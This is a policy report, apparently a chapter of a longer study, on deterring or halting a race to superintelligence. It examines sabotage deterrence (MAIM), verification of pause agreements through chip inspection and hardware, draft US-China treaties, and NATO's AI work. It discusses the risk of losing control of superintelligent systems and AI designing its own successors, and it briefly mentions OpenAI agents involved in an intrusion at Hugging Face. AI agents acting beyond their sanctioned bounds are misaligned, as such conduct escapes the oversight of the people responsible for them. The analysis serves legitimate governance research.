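The effect of openness also depends on what developers disclose. The warnings about openness concern capabilities, which reveal who is ahead. Evidence that a developer is keeping its precautions could make its promise to go slowly more credible without revealing how advanced its models are. In practice, the two kinds of information are difficult to separate, because a thorough safety test also measures what a model can do.

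## Could rivals deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects?

Threatening sabotage might slow a rival's AI project, but it probably wouldn't stop a determined state from trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. The threat is also dangerous because a state that fears a rival's AI would have to strike before the project succeeded, without knowing how close it was. Nuclear deterrence mostly avoids this danger because a nuclear power can wait until an enemy attacks and still retaliate.

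### How the threat is supposed to work

In most of the race models above, a state that falls behind can only speed up, take fewer precautions or accept defeat. Real states can also interfere with a rival's work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of such interference could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one.

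A state that built superintelligence first might gain a decisive advantage or lose control of the system. Either outcome would threaten its rivals' survival, so they would disable the project before it was finished. A state that expects sabotage has little reason to start the project.

A rival might begin with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with covert sabotage gives the developer a chance to stop before the conflict grows. Under the proposal, governments would also tell each other which projects they would not tolerate, allow some inspection, and build large data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

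Two other policies accompany the threat. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue groups. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, describes competitiveness as ensuring that others don't reach superintelligence first. If he is right, competitiveness is hard to reconcile with the threat, because a state would be trying to reach superintelligence first while threatening to sabotage rivals for trying to do the same.

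Hendrycks and his co-authors say that states already have the means and the motive to sabotage each other's AI projects, and that governments should make the resulting standoff safer. They deny that they advocate attacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as precedents the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. But Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and North Korea built an arsenal anyway.

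### Striking first instead of striking back

Deterrence of this kind needs several things:

- a red line that both sides recognise
- a way to see when a rival crosses it
- the time and means to respond
- a threat that the rival believes and fears more than it wants the prize
- assurance that a state which holds back will be left alone

Nuclear deterrence meets these conditions fairly well. A launch is an unmistakable red line, and sensors can detect it. Each side also has enough protected weapons to retaliate after a first strike. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence stable and check whether AI sabotage shares them. They find four missing: a clear red line, visibility, reliable attribution of attacks and a shared understanding of the rules. They consider the other three doubtful, including the effectiveness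 of an attack.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that critics are applying the wrong test. They argue that MAIM relies on pre-emption, so a state doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike. Nor does a state need to identify a saboteur, because a developer that expects sabotage to make its project fail has reason to hold back, no matter who would carry it out. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and want it to last only until states can build an arrangement that is easier to verify.

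The reply on attribution is only partly convincing. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that states can use early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. An anonymous attack is a poor warning, because the victim may not know who is objecting, or to what, and might mistake the attack for an accident or a crime.

Mazarr has a more basic objection. He thinks the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could win by striking first, and that MAIM would make first strikes the normal way of keeping order.

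### Where is the red line, and who can see it?

The proposal's clearest red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and design their own successors. Hendrycks expects this to take months and to be visible from outside.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, objects that this line comes too late. A rival would have to notice the change and respond in the short time between ordinary automated programming and a decisive advantage. The developer could also approach the line in many small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. A model built to write software well will probably be good at AI research too, so there may be no separate project to forbid.

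Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line can be vague and still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. But a red line on AI development would affect ordinary business in a way that a red line on attacking power grids does not. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that most frontier AI companies are planning for an intelligence recursion, so a vague line would leave it unclear how much of those companies' planned work would cross it.

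MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other governments could monitor these more easily, but the earlier line would delay some of AI's benefits.

Spotting a violation may be even harder than defining one. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), describes two possible errors. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. Or it might watch the chips closely but fail to notice that China had found a better algorithm. Senior American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that had cost much less to develop than its American competitors.

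Nuclear tests left physical evidence. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. Still, some senior American officials refused to believe the test had happened until they saw more evidence. Superintelligence would leave no such trace in the air. Even OpenAI was slow to link the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents, and a foreign intelligence service would have far less access to a laboratory's work.

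Inspections would help, but MIRI points out that governments would use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and without inspections they might not know when to carry out the threat. Spying could provide some of the missing information, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that security at most AI companies was lax in 2025. But Arnold warns that spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its technology. A developer might also spread false information to appear less advanced than it is.

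### Could sabotage stop a project in time?

MIRI thinks it plausible that an intelligence recursion would move too fast for a rival to respond. But Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. Delaney explains in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that the proposal works best if AI progresses at a moderate speed. A rival may not notice very fast progress until it is too late, and if progress is very slow, the leader may never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking.

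The physical side of AI development favours saboteurs for now. Frontier data centres are so large and give off so much heat that developers can't easily hide them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Sabotage can delay a project more easily than it can stop one permanently, though. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to an earlier version after an attack. They can also rebuild data centres or move the work elsewhere. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have, according to MIRI. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, which slowed both sides but stopped neither. The exercises are a small sample, and the effects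 of sabotage in them depended partly on the rules and the players.

If developers learned to train frontier models across many smaller sites, a saboteur would have to find and disable far more targets. Protecting and dispersing the equipment would take time and money, so the threat of sabotage could still slow a project down. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which they call "a dangerously unstable situation".

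Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. This complicates nonproliferation, because a company would have to keep out terrorists and criminals while remaining vulnerable to a foreign government.

Once people have downloaded an open model, an attack on its developer can't remove their copies. But rivals can also use open models to see what a company can do and to catch up, so they have less reason to fear domination. Rivals learn much less from open models about the ones a company keeps private.

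### Would anyone believe the threat?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that even a credible threat of sabotage would deter a state. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that a state loses about as much by stopping its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try.

This objection depends on how much a state would lose from a failed bid for superintelligence compared with what it would gain from a successful one. Suppose the state gains *G* if its bid succeeds and loses *K* if it fails, and rivals would stop the bid with probability *p*. Racing is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pK* on average, and holding back is worth 0, so the threat deters only if *p* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *K*). If *G* and *K* are both 10, sabotage has to succeed more than half the time. If *K* is only 1, it has to succeed more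 than about 91% of the time. If a failed bid leaves the state no worse off than holding back, as Rehman and colleagues suggest, any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile.

Climbing the ladder raises *K*, which would make deterrence easier. MIRI warns that climbing also changes the threat from stopping the project to punishing the whole country, with a much greater risk of uncontrolled escalation.

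A country that sabotages a rival's AI project also has reason to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the first Trump administration's nuclear policy, published in 2018, allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja treat the vague American nuclear threat as evidence that ambiguity deters, but the same threat could deter China from sabotaging American data centres. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without using nuclear weapons.

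Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threatening sabotage can be useful even if it fails to deter a rival. The threat makes the rival divert money from research to protection, and might push it towards less risky methods. If the rival carries on anyway, its intentions become clearer. Most governments today would regard a missile strike on a civilian data centre as far worse than training a large model, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change once governments see a bid for superintelligence as a bid for total power.

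Delaney estimates the overall odds, assuming that the United States leads. He puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power at 70%. If it did expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it would use sabotage serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are one analyst's judgements, but they illustrate how the odds fall when a strategy depends on several uncertain steps.

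Threats also work better when states that hold back are safe from sabotage. Suppose that in the calculation above, a state that holds back still faces a 20% chance of sabotage and would lose the same *K*. With *G* and *K* both at 10, sabotage of a racing state would then have to succeed 60% of the time, instead of 50%, to deter racing. The steady covert sabotage in MIRI's exercises would weaken deterrence because it gives a state less to gain by stopping. Delaney thinks China would have to limit its own AI development as well, since the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead.

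### The danger of attacking too early

A government needs less evidence to justify an attack when the stakes are higher. Suppose it thinks domination by a rival would be ten times as bad as the war an attack would start, and that an attack would certainly stop the project. If it weighs only these two harms, it should attack once it sees more than a 10% chance that the rival is about to succeed. Even if its estimates were accurate, nine out of ten attacks at that threshold would hit projects that weren't about to succeed.

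Arnold describes a spiral of fear in which each side expects to be attacked if it looks close to superintelligence, and so considers striking first. In their 2025 commentary, Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information and sudden breakthroughs could lead to war, but they blame the race to superintelligence. They think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might start a preventive war whether or not anyone had adopted MAIM, and that agreed red lines and steady communication would make such a war less likely. They are right that the danger exists without the doctrine, but a government that adopted it would also prepare attacks and watch for reasons to launch them, and it could do both long before it had reliable inspections.

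Mazarr considers a sudden transfer of power unlikely. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would force a rival to act. If he is right, MAIM would be less necessary, and it would be harder to tell when a state had crossed the red line.

He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each watches the other closely and tries not to fall far behind. Both countries would also protect and disperse their data centres and prepare society for AI-related attacks and accidents. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also draw on the Cold War to argue for more resilient AI infrastructure. This approach is nearly the opposite of keeping projects vulnerable. It would reduce the temptation to strike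 first, but also make a project harder to stop if its developer was about to lose control.

### Has any government adopted the doctrine?

No government appears to have publicly adopted MAIM. Mazarr, writing in early 2026, said neither the United States nor China seemed to be thinking this way. American officials assumed their country was ahead and could stay ahead, while most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual and thought using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. The commitments the two governments published later that year include no threat to disable each other's projects.

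Either government may have secret plans to sabotage the other's AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja think that preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is part of a military cyber command's normal work. Such plans might help a state stop a project, but they can't deter a rival that doesn't know about them.

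## What would make an agreement to pause or slow AI hold?

An agreement to pause the development of more capable AI systems could hold if each side expected to catch the other cheating while there was still time to respond. Inspectors could probably learn enough by checking chips and data centres, but governments have not yet built the inspection system this would require. A pause also becomes harder to sustain over time if states keep adding chips, because a cheat could catch up faster.

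### When the threat of a renewed race is enough

States that play a prisoner's dilemma only once will both race. If they expect to play again, each can threaten to race in later rounds if the other cheats. In the earlier example of a two-state race, with the cost of catastrophe, *C*, set at 1, a state's payoff in each round is 0.70 if it races alone, 0.50 if both hold back, 0.125 if both race and −0.15 if it holds back alone.

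Suppose each state holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. A state that cheats gains 0.20 in the first round (0.70 instead of 0.50) and loses 0.375 in every later round (0.125 instead of 0.50). If each round is worth a fraction δ of the one before it, all later rounds together are worth δ/(1 − δ) times the present one. Holding back is the better choice if 0.375 × δ/(1 − δ) is more than 0.20, which happens when δ is above about 0.35. If a round lasts a year, a government that values next year at more than about 35% of this year would keep the agreement.

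Most governments would pass that test, but it assumes there will be a next round. A breakout, a secret or sudden advance by a party to the agreement, might give the cheat a decisive advantage. The victim could no longer punish the cheat, which might go on getting 0.70 in every round instead of the 0.50 from restraint. Caring more about the future would then make cheating more attractive.

An agreement is slightly more likely to hold if states doubt that breaking out of it would succeed. If a failed breakout leads back to a mutual race, a state that values the next round at 90% of the present one would cheat only if it thought the breakout had more than a 61% chance of ending the contest. This calculation also optimistically assumes that the players survive a catastrophe and carry on.

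### How good must the inspectors be?

If nobody can punish a successful breakout, the other side has to discover it before it succeeds. As with threats of sabotage, a cheat expects to lose if the chance of being discovered in time is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain from a breakout that isn't discovered in time and *L* is the loss from one that is. In the worked example, *G* is 0.20 and *L* is 0.375, so inspectors need only a 35% chance of catching a cheat. If *G* were 2, they would need an 84% chance.

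False alarms make deterrence harder because they reduce what a state gains by being honest. If inspectors wrongly accused an honest state 10% of the time, and each accusation restarted the race, inspectors would need a 41% chance of catching a real cheat to deter cheating.

Detecting a violation helps only if other states still have time to respond. The response window is the time a state has to act on a breakout before it becomes decisive, and finding the evidence uses up only part of it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites an American assessment of verification for START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The assessment distinguished between collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. Gan also summarises a 2023 study in which Mauricio Baker drew lessons for AI from nuclear verification, stressing quick detection and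 rules that the parties can update as the technology changes.

### What would they check?

Inspectors would start with chips, because a frontier data centre is much harder to hide than an algorithm, which fits on a memory stick. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientific advisers, gives three reasons to focus on computing power: frontier AI needs it, inspectors can measure it, and relatively few companies and places supply it.

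Each state would first declare its chips and data centres. Inspectors could then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. States could begin this immediately if they let the inspectors in, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). A more advanced method would have each chip report its own location.

Inspectors would also have to look for undeclared chips. They could compare sales records with declarations, watch for unexplained electricity use, question whistleblowers and visit suspicious sites at short notice. Intelligence agencies would help, as they do with nuclear programmes.

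Counting chips doesn't show how they are used, because the same chip can train a new model or run an existing one (inference). MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research suggests that inspectors might confirm that the type and quality of a data centre's chips rule out large training runs. But it warns that monitoring only large sites would encourage cheats to spread a training run over many small ones. MIRI would prefer chips that can only run inference.

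Spreading a training run across many sites is still difficult. The largest decentralised run so far was about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. This is reassuring for now, but developers have had little reason to get good at decentralised training while they can legally build enormous data centres. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* says that checking only totals, such as the share of computing power used for training, probably won't stop a determined state.

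Hardware could do some of the closer checking. In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a second processor that sits with the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. This processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done, or stop the chip from breaking an agreed rule.

China would suspect an American-designed processor of containing a backdoor, and the United States would suspect the same of a Chinese one. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two processors, one from each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ. They expect that doubling the security cost, for example from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, would be acceptable.

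Factories could also produce compromised devices. If inspectors took apart one in every thousand devices, chosen at random, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but only about a 10% chance with a batch of 100. Such inspections are useful against a secret data centre, which needs many chips, but much less useful against the theft of a finished model, for which a single compromised device may be enough.

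The methods for verifying an AI agreement do not yet amount to a working system. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the University of Oxford, concludes that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes combines simple verification hardware with a data centre that both sides have checked and trust to run confidential tests.

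### Openness can itself be a threat

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the openness that would prove compliance can threaten a state's security. In the case of AI, a state that reassures a rival by sharing a list of its data centres also shows the rival where to strike. Inspectors might also learn how a company trains its models or how an army uses them.

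The nuclear powers checked each other's compliance with arms agreements while revealing very little. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container large enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did similar work in Utah. The inspectors did not need to see how the factory built its missiles. A shared data centre might do something similar for AI by running an agreed test on a secret model and releasing only the result.

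An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. Better analysis of monitoring data catches more cheating but also reveals more secrets. If a state limits what the monitors see, more doubt remains, and domestic opponents can use it to demand further checks. Past missile inspections avoided much of this because a missile has a known size, which helped negotiators decide what inspectors could ignore. That decision would be harder for AI because a dangerous training run has no equivalent feature.

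Verification also can't force anyone to comply. The United States accused Russia for years of violating the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but it couldn't stop the violations it believed it had detected, and it left the treaty in 2019.

### David Sacks's objection

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, thinks a slowdown agreement would be foolish because nobody could check whether China was honouring it. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said in September 2026, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He contrasted this with the US-Soviet nuclear rivalry.

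No adequate monitoring system exists today. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* sets out the technical objections before arguing against them: states would reject monitoring that leaked their secrets, the methods that protect secrets are not yet robust, and China's government could try to subvert any device that monitored its chips.

The Oxford report estimates that verification is a few years away, so the claim that "we can't verify" is at most true for now. Inspectors need only enough chance of catching violations to deter cheating, and in the worked example a 35% chance is enough. They can also work without trust between the parties. Washington and Moscow sent inspectors to each other's factories precisely because they didn't trust each other. The comparison with missiles has its limits, but a data centre with thousands of chips is also a large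 object.

Sacks also argues that China would race ahead if the United States paused without an agreement, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. In June he put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. MIRI's researchers, who want a pause, largely agree. They estimate that the closest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause, and conclude that both countries must stop together.

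Sacks considers it very unlikely that China would join an agreement to pause or slow AI, and says it has already rejected a slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*. The Associated Press reports that an account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked on its own companies. That would require the United States to go first, which Sacks would hardly accept.

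Researchers have shown more interest. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Chinese and Western researchers explore what the two countries could and could not verify (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They think verification could make more cooperation possible on dangers that cross borders. Researchers can't commit their governments to an agreement, but inspections would need experts on both sides who had already worked out the methods.

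### Two draft agreements

Two American groups have drafted detailed terms for the United States and China. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called Plan A, which the group's *AI 2040* announcement describes as a recommendation, not a prediction. MIRI published a stricter draft in November 2025, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues.

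| | Plan A | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| **When progress stops** | In 2035, when AI matches top human experts | As soon as the agreement takes effect |
| **For how long** | Five years | Until it is safe to continue, perhaps decades |
| **Training** | Only in audited clusters of chips | None above 10²⁴ operations; approval and monitoring above 10²² |
| **Research** | Open to the other side | Ban on work that advances towards superintelligence |
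| **Chips** | Declared and counted | Monitored sites for any group larger than 16 H100s |
| **Response to cheating** | Destruction of computing power added since the deal | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |

In Plan A, the two governments make their deal in 2029, and each continues to regulate its own companies. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that about 99% of relevant computing power sits in large data centres that states could declare. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and the checks would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. A secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones.

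Plan A's most original proposal is for what happens if the deal collapses. Each side would hold a switch that could disable the other's new chips, or each would build its data centres where the other could destroy them without bloodshed. For example, the United States might build some in Mongolia, and China might build some in Canada. Either arrangement would raise *L* in the inspection rule, because a cheat would lose its newest chips. But the switch would also work against an honest state, which would have to trust its rival not to make a false accusation as an excuse to use it.

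MIRI's draft would stop progress much earlier. Its upper limit of 10²⁴ operations is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took to train. The limit of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, corresponds to hardware that cost about $500,000 in 2025. By rough arithmetic, 16 of these chips running at half their rated speed would need about four years to reach the upper limit but only two weeks to reach the lower one. The chip limit would therefore do little to prevent small training runs without approval.

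The ban on research is the most controversial term, and Scher and colleagues say they dislike it too. They include it because better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, a permitted run could achieve what takes nine times as much computing power today. To compensate, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall from 16 to one within about two and a half years.

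The research ban would be difficult to enforce, since researchers can do important work with just a notebook. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and it would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. It also proposes that inspectors confirm that permitted training runs use only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

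The two groups disagree most about when to stop. Plan A lets states enjoy more of AI's benefits and gives them years to build a verification system before the pause. MIRI objects to waiting because nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous. Once such a model exists, states must control its use as well as the training of new ones. Its theft also becomes a serious danger, because a limit on training runs can't undo a leak.

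MIRI thinks its draft would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but admits that they lack the political will. It also accepts that inspections could leak secrets and that governments could abuse their new powers. Plan A has the same political problem. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan assumes a president will quickly take charge of the laboratories, negotiate inspections and bind the country for a decade. American presidents rarely have that much control, and a successor could withdraw.

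### How long could a pause last?

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled such an agreement between a leader and a follower six months behind. In his model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, but there is less to learn as the gap narrows, so if only the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up.

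If the leader and the follower both pause, the gap between them stays the same, but in the model both keep installing chips. Their computing power doubles every six months and their research speed every twelve, so a follower that quits the pause later closes the same gap faster. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. The leader therefore has less time to respond to a later exit, even if both sides complied until then.

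Gan then asks when both states would still choose to cooperate. A state gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 from an undetected breakout and 1.0 if both race. Compared with complying, a state that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if the other side discovers the breakout in time. By the inspection rule, monitors need a 32% chance (0.7/2.2) of discovering a breakout within the window. They have to look more intensively if the window is shorter.

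Neither state will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. At the assumed price, that much buys monitoring that takes 6.89 months to reach a 32% chance of detecting a breakout. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. Faster monitoring could still deter a breakout after that, but it would cost more than the 1.5 gained.

Changing one assumption at a time moves the date considerably:

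| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Both sides do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |

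With cheaper monitoring, the agreement lasts almost to the end of the planned 36-month pause. By month 31.8, a side that cheats would not have time to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule, so the game no longer applies.

Matched safety research makes cooperation more valuable. In the example, it cuts the risk of catastrophe during cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. Each state then has more to lose from a breakout and will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough. The two sides would also have to verify the safety research, but the same inspectors might be able to do both jobs.

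In the last row, a follower with the leader's computing power would catch up in 4.4 months, even if it started six months behind. The same could happen in the real rivalry. Restrictions on chip exports lengthen that time by limiting the follower's computing power, but China resents them and may be less willing to sign any agreement as a result.

These dates are far more precise than the evidence behind them. Gan wrote the working paper alone, using AI software to derive and check the algebra and to write the code. He says that some of the values in the payoffs aren't based on evidence, and he calls the calibration illustrative. Several of the model's numbers, including the 12-month catch-up time, come from the AI Futures Project, so the model isn't an independent test of Plan A.

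Some of the model's assumptions also matter more than its exact numbers. One is that being overtaken is a strategic defeat. Yet in the model's main example, a leader that restarted on schedule would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only that achievement counted, the follower would gain little by cheating.

The threat to restart may also not be believable. When Gan replaces the game's mild risks with those of his full simulation, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused and lose than race. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only until month 10.4. A more dangerous technology gives both sides a stronger reason to sign, but it also makes it harder to punish cheating by restarting.

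Enough monitoring to deter a state from breaking out would also not reliably stop one that tried. With a 32% chance of detection, a state that broke out anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which at the start of the pause would cost more than three times what cooperation is worth. The agreement could therefore hold if both governments calculate as Gan assumes, but fail if one misjudges the odds.

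The model leaves out the security risk of openness, which would make an agreement harder to sustain, and repeated renewals, which might make it easier. Even within the model, it is still an equilibrium for both states to race, so a workable agreement is possible but not guaranteed.

The window shrinks during the pause in every version that starts with one, because computing power keeps growing. This general result is more robust than the date when the agreement fails. Plan A's five-year pause is more than three times as long as the agreement lasts in the main example, so it would need much cheaper monitoring or a way to stop new chips from helping a cheat. Its switches and foreign data centres might stop them if they worked quickly enough. A cap on computing power would keep the window from shrinking more directly, but it would also limit everyday uses of AI. Secure chips that could only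 run existing models would avoid that limit, because states could keep adding them without making a breakout any faster.

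## What do military alliances do about AI today?

Military alliances focus most of their AI work on adopting AI quickly and making their members' systems work together. They have agreed on principles for responsible use, though these bind members only politically, and they have begun to use frontier models to protect their networks. They do very little to prevent loss of control over AI. Alliances already have the staff, budgets and secure networks that a new inspection system would have to acquire, but the main AI dispute among allies in 2026 was about who could use the best American models.

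### NATO's principles and what binds its members

NATO adopted its first AI strategy in October 2021. In it, NATO and its members commit to six principles for any AI application they develop or consider deploying:

- **Lawfulness:** it complies with national and international law, including humanitarian law.
- **Responsibility and accountability:** a human is clearly responsible for it.
- **Explainability and traceability:** people can understand it and review how it works.
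- **Reliability:** it has a well-defined use, and testing for that use continues throughout its life.
- **Governability:** people can detect unintended consequences and switch it off if it misbehaves.
- **Bias mitigation:** developers and users take steps to reduce unintended bias.

These are political promises. NATO calls them "a baseline for Allies" and says they do not replace existing obligations. It sets no penalty for breaking them.

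NATO revised the strategy in July 2024, after ChatGPT and similar systems had spread. It now considered it vital to use such technologies, where applicable, "as soon as possible", and called the safety concerns "significant, particularly for military use". Its main responses to those concerns were to influence international norms and to set up testing that could show whether an application was safe and met the six principles. NATO also promised "measurable steps to integrate AI" through its Defence Planning Process, in which allies agree what each will contribute to the common defence. These targets are not legally binding, but allies will notice if a government misses one.

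In October 2022 NATO announced a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, with one nominee from each member, to turn the principles into practical tools and a certification standard. NATO's own bodies must comply with the standard once the board issues it, while members may use the tools "on a voluntary basis" (NATO 2022). Even inside NATO, the people who run AI projects assess their own compliance. The board must also avoid creating "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI", which limits how far it can slow a project down.

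Two other bodies look for new technology. The Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) runs competitions for start-ups and has a network of test centres. The NATO Innovation Fund invests more than €1 billion from 24 allies in young companies.

NATO's firmest rules are about compatibility. Its digital strategy of January 2026 says that NATO's own bodies "shall strive" to meet the strategy's goals, while members are only "advised and strongly encouraged" to follow them (NATO, 2026). But the framework becomes "mandatory for all Nations upon joining federated networks", the linked systems that allies use for consultation and NATO-led operations. A country that wants its forces to fight in a NATO formation therefore has to make its systems compatible. The strategy also says that the wide use of AI in NATO's digital services "shall be promoted and accelerated", with "consideration"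 for the six principles.

### What NATO has bought

In March 2025 the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys and runs much of the alliance's technology, acquired a version of Maven, a system from the American company Palantir that helps commanders analyse battlefield data. That November the agency signed a multi-million-dollar contract for an AI-enabled cloud, according to Google Cloud (2025). The cloud is "air-gapped", meaning it is not connected to the internet, and serves a centre in Poland where NATO and Ukraine study the lessons of the war.

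NATO also uses frontier models to look for weaknesses in its own networks. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published on 17 November 2026, says that the company gives NATO's core institutions access to its advanced cybersecurity models. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads or writes) a month. That is heavy use, but OpenAI doesn't say how many flaws NATO found or fixed. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* reports that OpenAI also supported Crossed Swords, a 2026 exercise in which participants built and deployed AI agents for cyber operations, with an emphasis on human oversight.

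Allied leaders endorsed this direction at their summit in Ankara. Interfax-Ukraine's *NATO allies reaffirm commitment to Article 5 of Washington Treaty* quotes the sentence on AI from NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (8 July 2026): "We are developing an interoperable transatlantic warfighting cloud and adopting powerful AI models." The sentence describes work already under way and gives no date or budget. Secunda TV's *Declarația Summitului NATO de Ankara*, a Romanian text of the declaration, contains nothing else on AI, including AI safety, though it was apparently translated from a draft, since it leaves one sum blank.

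Dylan Browne, the head of the NCIA, treats the sentence as an agreement to act. EconoTimes' *NATO Agency Chief Urges Faster Military Technology Adoption* (2026) reports that he described the cloud as a digital environment linking command centres with aircraft, ships and submarines. His agency plans €2.7 billion of business over two years, but that includes satellites, command systems and ordinary cybersecurity as well as AI.

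In July 2025, twelve NATO allies committed to roll out a new digital network by 2030 (NATO, 2025). Getting all 32 members to share a cloud will be harder, partly because many governments want a "sovereign" cloud that no foreign power controls. An analyst quoted in the British defence think tank RUSI's *Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (2025) said allies had little consensus on what "sovereign" meant, which delayed purchases and made systems harder to connect.

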